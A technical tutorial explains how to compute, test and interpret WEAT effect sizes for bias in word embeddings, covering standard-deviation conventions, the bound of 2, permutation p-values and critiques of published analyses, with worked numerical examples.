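# Effect Sizes in Association Tests for Model Bias: How to Compute, Test and Interpret Them

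## What an association test measures

An association test for model bias compares the numbers a machine-learning model uses to represent words, sentences or images. It takes two groups of items, such as men's names and women's names, and two ideas, such as career and family. For each group, it computes how much closer the items are to the first idea than to the second, and then it compares the two groups. Researchers call the result an effect size. A value near zero means that the groups hardly differ, and a large positive value means that they differ in the direction the tester expected.

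Most tests of this kind descend from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT to look for human stereotypes in vectors computed from web text. Its design comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a reaction-time test that psychologists give to people. Auditors of AI systems now use WEAT, and often describe its result in psychologists' terms as a "small", "medium" or "large" effect.

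### Words as lists of numbers

An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that a program can process it. The vector places the word at a point in space. GloVe, the embedding method behind the main 2017 results, starts from counts of the other words that occur within a ten-word window, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. GloVe uses only text as input, without a dictionary or a list of stereotypes.

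The usual way to compare two vectors is by the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that an embedding had two numbers per word, with "John" at (4, 3), "Amy" at (3, 4), "office" at (2, 0) and "wedding" at (0, 3). The vectors for both names have length 5, so for John:

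cos(John, office) = (4 × 2 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 2) = 0.8

cos(John, wedding) = (4 × 0 + 3 × 3) / (5 × 3) = 0.6

Amy's similarity is 0.6 with "office" and 0.8 with "wedding", the reverse of John's. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Vector length doesn't affect it, so if "office" were at (20, 0), John's similarity to it would still be 0.8.

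A real embedding works the same way with more numbers, 300 per word in the 2017 study. Nobody can picture a space that large, and a cosine of 0.8 has no plain meaning by itself. Caliskan and colleagues acknowledge this but say their method relies on comparing distances, not on interpreting any single one. In the toy example, John is 0.2 closer to "office" than to "wedding", and Amy is 0.2 closer to "wedding" than to "office". An association test builds on differences like these.

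### The reaction-time test behind it

The IAT assumes that people sort things faster when the sorting rule agrees with associations they already have. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduces the test with a thought experiment. People are asked to say "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female face or name, which is easy. If the rule is then reversed for names but not faces, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, most people would have to slow down a good deal to avoid mistakes.

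The laboratory version replaces the spoken words with two keys and runs in five steps. In the test of flowers against insects, a participant

1. sorts flower names and insect names with the left and right keys;
2. sorts pleasant and unpleasant words with the same two keys;
3. does both at once, with flowers and pleasant words sharing a key;
4. practises the flower and insect sorting with the keys swapped;
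5. does both at once again, now with insects and pleasant words sharing a key.

Half the participants did the two combined tasks in the opposite order. The score is the difference in average response time between the combined tasks. In this first experiment, 32 psychology students were on average 167 milliseconds slower on the insect-and-pleasant pairing. Their scores correlated only weakly with the likes and dislikes they reported. Psychologists still argue about how well such a delay measures an individual's attitudes.

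To compare results across tests, psychologists convert them to a common scale, Cohen's d. Jacob Cohen's *A Power Primer* (1992) defines d as the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their group's mean. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a medium difference between two groups is 7.5 points and a large one is 12. Cohen meant "medium" to be a difference that a careful observer could see with the naked eye, and admitted that he set the values subjectively.

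Every participant in an IAT does both combined tasks, so there is one set of delays rather than two groups of people to compare. The effect size d is the average delay divided by the standard deviation of the delays. Greenwald and colleagues got a d of 1.35 for flowers and insects, using the logarithms of the response times. Because the standard deviation measures how much participants differ from one another, d depends on how consistent the preference is across participants as well as how strong it is on average.

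### Replacing people with words

WEAT uses the same layout as the IAT, but it measures cosine similarity between word embeddings instead of how quickly a person presses a key. A high cosine corresponds to a fast response.

The items being compared form two target sets, X and Y, and the words for the two ideas form two attribute sets, A and B. In the career test, X holds eight men's names (Bill, Greg, Jeff, John, Kevin, Mike, Paul, Steve) and Y holds eight women's names, including Amy, Diana, Lisa and Sarah. A holds eight career words, such as "salary", "office" and "executive", and B holds eight family words, such as "children", "wedding" and "cousins". Each name's association score is its average cosine similarity to the career words minus its average cosine similarity to the family words. The WEAT effect size is the difference between the average scores of the men's and women's names, divided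 by the standard deviation of all sixteen scores.

The tests use lists because many words have several meanings ("Bill" is also an invoice), so a single pair of words would give a noisy reading. A list of eight or twenty-five words reduces some of this noise. Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from the psychological studies they wanted to replicate. For the career test, they used exactly the 32 words that Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002) had shown to website visitors in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*.

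### What the 2017 study found

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors that GloVe's developers had already trained on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). They reasoned that ready-made vectors were impartial and were what real applications would use. They ran ten tests, eight of which copied published IATs chosen because they covered attitudes common across society and had usable word lists. The other two used names from a field experiment on hiring, in which résumés with European-American names drew 50% more interview offers than identical résumés with African-American names.

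All ten tests gave results in the expected direction, with effect sizes from 1.06 to 1.81. The supplement repeats the tests on a second ready-made embedding, word2vec, which Google had trained on about 100 billion tokens of news. Five of the ten tests appear here beside the values for people.

| Target sets | Attribute sets | People (IAT), d | GloVe, effect size | word2vec, effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
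| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The agreement in direction is striking because the vectors come only from word counts. The sizes agree much less closely. The career and family test gives the weakest of the five human results but the strongest GloVe result. The results also differ between the two embeddings, with the race effect falling from 1.41 to 0.58 and the age effect disappearing. Caliskan and colleagues attribute the failed age test to a short word list and to names that are rare in the news corpus. An effect size therefore describes a particular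 set of vectors and words, not the English language in general.

One row of the original table does not appear above because its human value comes from a different test. The row reports the study's test of mathematics and arts against male and female terms, and gives a human value of 0.82. In Nosek and colleagues, that figure belongs to a test of whether people like mathematics better than the arts, which does not involve gender.

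The study also compared the vectors with real-world statistics. Across 50 occupations, the association of the occupation's name with female rather than male words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its US workers who were women in 2015. Across a set of names that both sexes use, the association correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. An embedding can place "nurse" near "she" because writers stereotype nurses, or because most nurses are women and writers mention it, and the cosine does not distinguish between these causes.

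### Why the numbers are not comparable

Caliskan and colleagues warn that their effect sizes and p-values do not have the same interpretation as the IAT's, because "the 'subjects' in our experiments are words, not people." GloVe's effect size for careers in the table is more than twice the human one, but this does not mean that GloVe is more than twice as biased about careers as people are.

The career row illustrates the warning. Both of its effect sizes are means divided by standard deviations, but the standard deviations measure different things. Nosek and colleagues had 38,797 usable tests, with an average delay of 95 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 133, which gives their 0.72. That standard deviation measures how much the delay varied between test-takers. In the WEAT figure of 1.81, the standard deviation measures how much sixteen first names vary in their cosines, not how much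 people vary. The supplement to the 2017 study compares an embedding to an average over everybody who wrote the text. The variation between writers is lost in that average and cannot be recovered from the vectors.

### Measuring a representation and measuring a system

WEAT is an intrinsic measure, which means it is computed from a model's internal representations. An extrinsic measure is computed from what a system does in a task. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a hiring classifier that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Given "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the program may fail to link "she" to the farmer, though it makes the link when the pronoun is "he". In both examples, the extrinsic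 measure is the difference in error rates.

Intrinsic tests became popular because they need only vectors and word lists, and run in seconds. An extrinsic test needs a working system and test data with the relevant groups marked, usually by hand.

Caliskan and colleagues made a similar distinction. They called an association "stereotyped" when it came from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and reserved "prejudiced" for actions based on such an association. They worried that a résumé screener might pick up these associations and act on them, but they did not test one. The only deployed product they examined was Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". They observed this behaviour but did not run a WEAT on the translator's own vectors to see whether its associations matched its translations.

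### From describing language to auditing models

WEAT began as a way to show that text carries the associations psychologists find in people, and social scientists still use it to trace stereotypes through historical corpora. Computer scientists soon began using it to predict whether a model would be biased in use, a shift that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) notes that variants now exist for image, speech and video models.

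Ono and colleagues describe Cohen's labels for d, small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8, as the conventional way to read a WEAT result. *RPAM* (2026), which adapts the test to models that generate text, applies the same thresholds to its own version of d.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a hiring audit in which six chat models acted as recruiters and rated, from 1 to 10, how well a job suited a candidate. Women averaged 7.53 when the posting used cooperative language and 6.72 when it used competitive language; for men the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Kitahara and Yamaguchi then ran WEAT on the postings themselves and found the competitive ones closer to male words, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. They present this as corroboration, but call it indirect because the vectors came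 from two separate embedding models, not from the chat models that did the rating.

All of those values are large by the conventional labels. The ratings show a difference in how the models treated candidates, and that evidence doesn't depend on the WEAT. Many audits have only the WEAT, so auditors need to know what they can conclude from a large value alone.

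## Calculating the effect size

The calculation starts with the cosine similarity between every target item and every attribute item. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Target set X contains "he" and "man", and Y contains "woman" and "she". Attribute set A contains "boss" and "architect", and B contains "nurse" and "receptionist".

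### From cosines to a raw difference

The first step gives each target item w its association score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

In the example "he" has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the words in B. So

s(he) = (0.6 + 0.7)/2 − (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5

The other scores are 0.3 for "man", −0.6 for "woman" and −0.3 for "she".

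The score shows which set of attribute words a word is closer to on average, and by how much. It does not show the overall level of similarity, so a word with averages of 0.95 and 0.45 would also score 0.5. Nor does it show which attribute words are responsible for the difference, and a single very close one can raise the average for its whole set.

The maximum association score depends on the attribute words. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, prove that it equals the distance between the average directions of A and B. If a model places career words and family words close together, every name gets a score near zero. Association scores from two models are therefore not on a common scale.

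The second step adds up the scores in each target set and subtracts:

test statistic = (0.5 + 0.3) − (−0.6 − 0.3) = 1.7

The permutation test uses this number (for these four words its p-value is 1/6, the lowest possible with so few). It is a poor measure of size because it grows with the length of the lists. This is easy to miss in WEFE, a Python package for testing word embeddings, which puts the difference of sums in its "result" field unless the user asks for the effect size. In its documentation, a test of eight female and eight male terms against family and career words has a result of 0.463 and an effect size of 0.451. The values are close, but with twice as many female and male terms of the same kind, the result would double while the effect size would stay the same.

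Taking means instead of sums removes the dependence on length and gives the raw difference:

raw difference = 0.4 − (−0.45) = 0.85

This is still in units of cosine similarity. When the sets are the same size, it is the test statistic divided by the number of items per set, here 1.7/2.

Averaging over a set hides the differences between its words. Suppose X and Y each contain two words, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Each word is much more strongly associated with one attribute set than the other, but both sets have a mean score of zero, so the raw difference and the effect size are zero too. Schröder and colleagues use a case like this to prove that words can have associations even when WEAT gives an effect size of zero.

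### Dividing by the spread

The last step turns the raw difference into the effect size:

WEAT effect size = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all scores in X and Y

The four scores average −0.025. Their differences from that average are 0.525, 0.325, −0.575 and −0.275, and the squares of these add up to 0.7875. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.444, so the effect size is 0.85/0.444, or about 1.92. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print 1.93, which you get by first rounding the standard deviation to 0.44.

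The division removes the unit, so the effect size would still be 1.92 if all four scores were a hundred times smaller (0.005, 0.003, −0.006 and −0.003). The effect size measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of these particular words' scores.

Published tests often involve very small differences in cosine similarity. The test files for *sweater*, an R package for running WEAT and related tests (Chan, 2022), reproduce the 2017 study's comparison of mathematics and arts words, with a raw difference of 0.0248 and an effect size of 1.055. The effect size is above 1 because the standard deviation of the sixteen scores is only 0.0235. The effect size alone doesn't show how small the raw difference is, so an audit should report both.

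### Which standard deviation

The effect size of 1.92 above uses the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of scores, N. The sample standard deviation divides it by N − 1 instead. The variance is then 0.7875/3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.512 and an effect size of about 1.66, more than a quarter of a point lower for the same words and cosines.

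The formula printed in 2017 has only "std-dev", which doesn't specify whether to divide by N or N − 1. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), who extended WEAT from words to sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, report in the supplement that the original code used N − 1, and they do the same. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) also use N − 1 in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, which traces WEAT effects back to individual training documents. WEFE instead calls a NumPy function whose default is to divide by N, and Schröder and colleagues also use N in their proofs.

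Switching from N − 1 to N multiplies the effect size by √(N/(N − 1)). That adds 15% with four target words, 3% with sixteen and 1% with fifty. The mathematics and arts result of 1.06 would be 1.09 in WEFE. A difference of 0.03 is small, but audits rank models by differences of about that size. Two packages can differ by that much on identical vectors, so an audit has to state which convention it used.

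### Why the value stops at 2

The standard deviation in the denominator covers both groups at once, so it contains the gap between them. Write Δ for the raw difference, and suppose that the two sets are equal in size. The overall mean then lies halfway between the group means, at a distance of Δ/2 from each. The population variance (the square of the standard deviation) splits into two parts:

variance of all scores = average variance within the groups + Δ²/4

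In the four-word example, the variance within the groups is 0.01625 and Δ²/4 is 0.180625. They add up to 0.196875, which is 0.444 squared.

If all the scores within each group were identical, the first part would be zero, the standard deviation would be exactly Δ/2, and the effect size would be Δ/(Δ/2) = 2. Any scatter within the groups makes the denominator larger and brings the effect size closer to zero. So with sets of equal size and the population standard deviation, the WEAT effect size always lies between −2 and 2. Schröder and colleagues prove the same bound differently, and show that the effect size reaches it only when all the items in X share one score and all the items in Y share another. If every item in both sets has the same score, the denominator is zero and the effect size is undefined.

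With the sample standard deviation, the maximum effect size is slightly lower. It is 2 × √((N − 1)/N) for N target words, which gives 1.94 for sixteen words and 1.73 for four.

Very short lists are therefore useless. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) considers target sets of one word each. A group of one has no scatter, so the effect size is 2 or −2 whatever the words are. Scores of 0.301 and 0.300 give the same maximum effect size as scores of 0.9 and −0.9.

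The value has another reading, as a correlation. Give every item in X the number 1 and every item in Y the number −1, and correlate those numbers with the association scores. For equal sets the correlation r works out as Δ divided by twice the population standard deviation, so

WEAT effect size = 2r

For the four words r is 0.96. Its square, 0.92, is the share of the variance in the scores that lies between the groups.

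### How it differs from Cohen's d

Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation within the groups, which leaves out the gap between them. It has no upper limit. Call it δ here, to keep it apart from the WEAT value. Dividing the top and bottom of the WEAT formula by the within-group standard deviation gives the conversion:

WEAT effect size = δ / √(1 + δ²/4)

The formula holds when the sets are equal in size and both standard deviations are population ones. (Cohen's d usually has N − 2 in its denominator, in which case the 1 under the root becomes (N − 2)/N.) The two measures nearly agree for small values, with a δ of 0.2 converting to 0.20 and a δ of 0.8 to 0.74. They differ more as δ grows, with a δ of 2 converting to 1.41, 5 to 1.86 and 10 to 1.96. A small increase near the top of the WEAT scale can therefore correspond to a very large change in δ, and Cohen's labels lose their usual meaning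 there.

The table shows the effect size with each of the three possible denominators for the four-word example and two of the 2017 results. For the 2017 results, the values in the first and third rows are calculated from the published effect sizes and the list lengths.

| Standard deviation | Four-word example | Mathematics/arts | Career/family |
|---|---|---|---|
| All target items, dividing by N | 1.92 | 1.09 | 1.87 |
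| All target items, dividing by N − 1 | 1.66 | 1.06 | 1.81 |
| Within groups, dividing by N − 2 (Cohen's d) | 4.71 | 1.22 | 4.9 |

Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, proposed scoring the IAT by dividing a person's average delay by the standard deviation of all that person's response times from both combined tasks. They called this score D, capitalized to mark both its similarity to Cohen's d and its difference. The WEAT effect size has the structure of D, but Caliskan and colleagues labelled it d, and most later papers have done the same.

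The confusion also appears in the sweater package. Its help page, *Calculation of WEAT effect size*, states that users can interpret the standardised value in the same way as Cohen's d, and the package offers to convert it to a correlation. For mathematics and arts, it returns 0.491, which is what the usual conversion from Cohen's d gives for the standardised value of 1.055. That value is not a Cohen's d, however, and the actual correlation between set membership and association score is 0.545.

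Another R package, PsychWordVec, lets the user choose the denominator. Its help page, *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT*, recommends the standard deviation over all target words and advises against the within-group one, because the latter "may overestimate the effect size" when the lists are short and their variances small. The four-word example is an extreme case, though its value of 4.71 is a correct Cohen's d and is an overestimate only if a reader takes it for a WEAT effect size.

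### Sets of unequal size

Caliskan and colleagues defined the test for target sets of equal size. They dropped African-American names that were too rare in the corpus, then deleted the same number of European-American names at random to make the sets equal again.

Auditors don't always notice that their sets have become unequal, because by default WEFE drops up to a fifth of the words in any set without warning if the model has no vector for them. Translation can also make sets unequal. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) extended WEAT to 24 languages, where one English word may need several translations or separate masculine and feminine forms.

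A difference of sums is misleading when the target sets X and Y differ in size. If X has three words and Y has two, and all five score 0.2, the sums still differ by 0.2. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore replaced the sums in the test statistic with means, which makes the statistic the raw difference between the two means. They kept the standard deviation over all target items as the denominator of the effect size.

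That fix is sound, but it changes the maximum effect size, which grows as the set sizes become more unequal. For sets of n₁ and n₂ items, a lemma by Schröder and colleagues implies a maximum of (n₁ + n₂)/√(n₁ × n₂) with the population standard deviation. This is 2.04 for sets of three and two, and 2.5 for sets of eight and two.

sweater handles the problem differently, and the result is harder to defend. According to the package's tests (2023), its function for the standard deviation returns the overall one when the two lists are equally long and the within-group one when they are not. Suppose an auditor adds a third male word with a score of 0.4 to the four-word example. The mean of X stays at 0.4 and the raw difference at 0.85. Under this rule, however, the effect size jumps from 1.66 to 5.77, because the added word has switched the calculation from one measure to another. With the overall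 sample standard deviation it would have moved to 1.76. The help page does warn that the adjustment works poorly for short lists. An auditor who wants to compare results across tests should trim the lists to equal length, or use Mukherjee and colleagues' version and report the sizes of both sets.

### What a negative value means

The sign depends on the order in which the tester enters the sets. Swapping X and Y or swapping A and B reverses it, but doing both leaves it unchanged. A negative value means that X, compared with Y, is closer to B than the tester expected. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that swapping the target sets would turn it into a positive association of the same size. A result of −1.5 is therefore as strong as one of 1.5, but readers need to know which set was X to interpret either.

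The sign of the effect size only shows how X's associations compare relative to Y's, not which attribute words either group is closer to. If "he" and "man" scored 0.5 and 0.3 while "woman" and "she" scored 0.2 and 0.1, the effect size would be positive, yet all four words would be closer to "boss" and "architect" than to "nurse" and "receptionist". A group's mean association score shows which attribute words it is closer to on average.

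### Scoring one item at a time

WEAT needs two target sets. For questions about single words, such as how female the vector for "nurse" is, Caliskan and colleagues defined a second measure, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). Later work calls it SC-WEAT, for single-category WEAT. Its numerator is the association score of one word. Its denominator is the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words, A and B together:

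WEFAT value of w = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

For "he" the four cosines are 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their population standard deviation is 0.255, so the value is 0.5/0.255 = 1.96, or 1.70 with the sample standard deviation. The algebra is the same as before, with attribute words in place of target words, so the value again lies between −2 and 2 for attribute sets of equal size.

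Because the denominators differ, a WEAT effect size depends on how much the association scores of the target words vary, while a WEFAT value depends on how much a single target word's similarity to the attribute words varies. Two occupations with the same association score can therefore have different WEFAT values if one is about equally close to all the female words and the other is very close to "she" and far from the rest. The 2017 paper uses s(w, A, B) for both the plain association score and the WEFAT value, so anyone reimplementing it should check which formula applies.

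WEFAT compares word vectors with facts. Each word in the list is paired with a real-world number, and a linear regression tests whether the WEFAT values predict that number. The 0.90 correlation between the 50 occupation names and women's share of those jobs is a WEFAT result, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. This is stronger evidence than a comparable WEAT effect size because it compares the vectors with employment statistics and not only with other vectors. But the correlation only describes the pattern across occupations. It would be the same if every WEFAT value were half as large, so an auditor can't use it to work out how many percentage points in women's share a value of 0.5 represents.

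The newer name, SC-WEAT, can also refer to a test of a whole list of target words. In PsychWordVec, SC-WEAT takes a list, such as 21 occupations, and returns one raw effect, one standardised effect size and one p-value for the whole list. A report that gives an SC-WEAT effect size should state whether it was calculated for a single word or a list.

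## Testing significance by permutation

The effect size of 1.92 for "he" and "man" against "woman" and "she" is close to the maximum, but with only four words, chance could easily produce a value that high. A permutation test measures how likely that is by keeping the association scores fixed, dividing the words into two groups in every possible way, and counting how many divisions give a gap at least as large as the original one.

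Caliskan and colleagues state the null hypothesis as no difference between the two sets of target words in their relative similarity to the two sets of attribute words. If it is true, the labels "X" and "Y" are arbitrary and any other division of the same words would do as well. The p-value is

p = number of splits with a test statistic at least as large as the observed one / number of all splits

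A low p-value means that few random divisions separate the scores as well as the tester's own division does. The test varies only the labels and keeps the vectors fixed, so the p-value doesn't show whether a second model trained on similar text would give the same result. It also isn't the probability that the model is unbiased.

### Which words to shuffle

The 2017 paper describes the test inconsistently. The text refers to "a random permutation of the attribute words", but the formula splits the target words and keeps the attribute sets A and B fixed. Later papers, including those by Mukherjee and colleagues and Ono and colleagues, follow the formula.

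In the career test, shuffling the target words tests whether it matters which names are men's and which are women's. Shuffling the attribute words tests whether it matters which words are about careers and which are about family. The observed raw difference is the same in both cases, but the splits to compare it with are different.

The number of equal splits depends only on the length of the lists, and it limits how low the p-value can go.

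| Words in each target set | Equal splits | Smallest possible one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |
| 16 | 601,080,390 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 25 | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A computer can go through 12,870 splits in moments. 10¹⁴ splits are too many, so for longer lists testers estimate the p-value from a random sample of splits. May and colleagues sampled with a precision of 10⁻⁵, so they could not observe a smaller p-value.

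The published test is one-sided, so it counts only splits that are more extreme in the expected direction. A two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction. When the sets are of equal size, swapping the groups in any split reverses the sign, so the two-sided p-value of a positive result is exactly twice the one-sided p-value. An auditor with no firm expectation about the direction should use the two-sided test.

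A strong association in the unexpected direction gives a one-sided p-value close to 1. Mukherjee and colleagues treat a p-value above 0.95 with a negative effect size as significant once the target sets are switched. This is reasonable, but counting p-values both below 0.05 and above 0.95 as significant amounts to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

### Why the p-value is never zero

The four words have scores of 0.5 ("he"), 0.3 ("man"), −0.6 ("woman") and −0.3 ("she"). They allow six splits:

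| First group | Second group | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| he, man | woman, she | 1.7 |
| he, she | man, woman | 0.5 |
| man, she | he, woman | 0.1 |
| he, woman | man, she | −0.1 |
| man, woman | he, she | −0.5 |
| woman, she | he, man | −1.7 |

Only the observed split, out of the six possible, reaches 1.7, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. The two-sided value is 1/3. No set of scores for four words could give lower p-values, so a non-significant result here isn't evidence that the association is absent. More generally, Schröder and colleagues point out that the test can confirm that a model contains a stereotype but can't prove that it doesn't.

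The formula printed in 2017 gives p = 0 instead, because it counts only splits with a statistic strictly greater than the observed one, which excludes the observed split itself. The paper's text has the correct version, "the observed (or greater) difference", but later papers copied the formula. Ono and colleagues still printed the strict inequality in 2026.

Statisticians have dealt with this mistake in other fields. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found it throughout the literature on gene activity. Their argument is simple. The observed arrangement is always one of the possible arrangements, so a test that goes through all of them can't return zero, and looking at only some of them can't give stronger evidence than looking at all. For m random splits, of which b reach the observed value, they recommend

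p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The added 1 stands for the observed split. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the drawn splits all differ from one another and from the observed one. Most programs allow repeats, which makes the formula's p-value slightly too large. With five items per group and 100 random splits, none reaching the observed value, the naive proportion is 0, the formula gives 0.0099, and the exact p-value is 0.0080.

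For lists of eight words, the strict inequality lowers the p-value by only 1/12,870, assuming no other split ties with the observed one. For very short lists, it changes the conclusion, and a well-known criticism of WEAT depends on the strict inequality.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* compares "door" with "curtain" in two tests, each using a single attribute word on each side. Both tests give an effect size of 2.0 and a reported p-value of 0.0, but in opposite directions. With "masculine" and "feminine", the test statistic is 0.021 and "door" seems more male than "curtain". With "woman" and "man", the statistic is 0.071 and "door" seems more female. The paper calls both associations "highly statistically significant" and concludes that a tester can get any desired result by choosing the attribute words.

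When one word is compared with one word, there are only two splits, the observed one and its reverse. If the observed statistic is positive, only the observed split has a statistic at least that large, so p is 0.5. If it is negative, both splits do, so p is 1. A valid p-value therefore cannot be below 0.5. The p-values of 0 come from using a strict inequality, which excludes the observed split from the count. The same inequality produces the values of 0.5 that the paper reports for negative statistics and labels "inconclusive".

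The example shows that the direction of a result can depend on the attribute words. It doesn't show that the permutation test finds significance in meaningless comparisons, because a correct test would also have rejected the null hypothesis in all of them.

### What the p-value adds to the effect size

The denominator of the effect size is the standard deviation of all the target words' scores, which doesn't change when words move between the groups. Ranking the splits by test statistic therefore gives the same order as ranking them by effect size. This means the p-value is the proportion of splits with an effect size at least as large as the observed one, and for a given set of scores, the effect size and the p-value determine each other.

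Effect size and significance are almost as closely linked when comparing different models. Over all equal splits of N target words, the effect size (computed with the sample standard deviation) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of exactly 2/√N, whatever the scores are. This standard deviation is 0.5 for two sets of eight words and 0.28 for two sets of twenty-five. If the distribution is roughly normal, an effect size must exceed about 3.3/√N to be significant at the one-sided 5% level. This threshold is 0.95 for two sets of six words, 0.82 for two sets of eight and 0.47 for two sets of twenty-five.

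Using only the effect sizes and list lengths, this approximation closely reproduces all ten p-values that Caliskan and colleagues published for GloVe. The effect size of 1.06 for mathematics and arts, with sixteen words, is 2.12 standard deviations above zero. This gives a p-value of 0.017, compared with the published 0.018. The effect size of 1.41 for European-American and African-American names, with 64 names, is 5.64 standard deviations above zero. This gives a p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds up to the published 10⁻⁸.

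When an audit reports a "large and highly significant" association, the size and the significance are therefore not separate pieces of evidence, because the p-value reflects the same effect size and the length of the lists. The p-value is still useful for checking that the lists are long enough for the effect size to mean anything.

Once every word in X scores higher than every word in Y, the p-value is at its minimum, but the effect size can still rise as the scores within each group move closer together. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) treats the p-value as a second measure of separation instead of a measure of significance, with 0 for perfect separation, 0.5 for none and 1 for perfect separation in the opposite direction. This is a fair description of what the p-value measures, except that it can never be exactly 0.

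### The dispute over averaging

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the test more fundamentally. They argue that "pre-averaging" discards information about uncertainty and creates false confidence. The permutation test uses association scores as its data, and in a test with eight words per set, each score is already an average of cosines with sixteen attribute words. These averages vary less than the cosines that go into them.

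They illustrate this with simulated data that contain no bias. They drew 256 values (16 target words times 16 attribute words) from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread they had seen among neutral words. From many such samples they chose an unusual one, with a test statistic of 0.39 and an effect size of 1.27. Going through all the splits gave two-sided p-values of 0.011 for the statistic and 0.0086 for the effect size. They then generated 10,000 new samples without bias and report that about 38% had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. If that were right, a result with a permutation p-value of about 0.01 would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

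It can't be right. An effect size of 1.27 corresponds to a correlation r of 0.635 between group membership and association score. For sixteen independent, normally distributed scores, chance correlations follow a known distribution:

t = r × √14 / √(1 − r²) = 3.08, with 14 degrees of freedom

The two-sided probability of a t that extreme is 0.8%, consistent with the permutation test. For 38% of the samples to exceed 1.27, the effect sizes would have to be spread about 2.7 times as widely as they are. The plot of the simulated effect sizes has an axis that runs to 5, but the WEAT effect size can't exceed 2 for sets of equal size, so the simulation must have computed some other quantity. The same 10,000 samples also give a p-value of 1% for the test statistic of 0.39, which agrees with the permutation test and contradicts the 38%.

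Averages vary less than raw values, but there are fewer of them, and in a significance test the two effects cancel out, at least for data like these. The general argument about averaging therefore fails as well. The association scores in the simulation have a standard deviation of 0.04, half that of the raw cosines. With eight scores per group, the standard error of the raw difference is 0.04 × √(2/8) = 0.02. The raw cosines give the same standard error. The raw difference combines four means of 64 cosines each, and each mean has a standard error of 0.08/√64 = 0.01, so the standard error of the difference is √4 × 0.01 = 0.02.

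Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also ran t-tests on the raw distances in their sample. The p-values were 0.02 for distances to the A words and 0.22 for distances to the B words, which they took as a sign that the permutation test exaggerates. But WEAT tests the difference between those two comparisons. The raw difference in their sample is 0.39/8, or 0.049, which is 2.4 standard errors from zero. That gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.015, so the raw data and the averages lead to nearly the same conclusion.

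Their argument about the effect size is stronger. Their plot of the individual distances shows nothing remarkable except a few outliers, and the raw difference of 0.049 is small. A reader could not learn either fact from the effect size of 1.27 alone.

### Attribute words as a fixed choice

The simulation draws every cosine independently. In a real embedding, all the names in a test share the same attribute words, a problem the permutation test can't detect.

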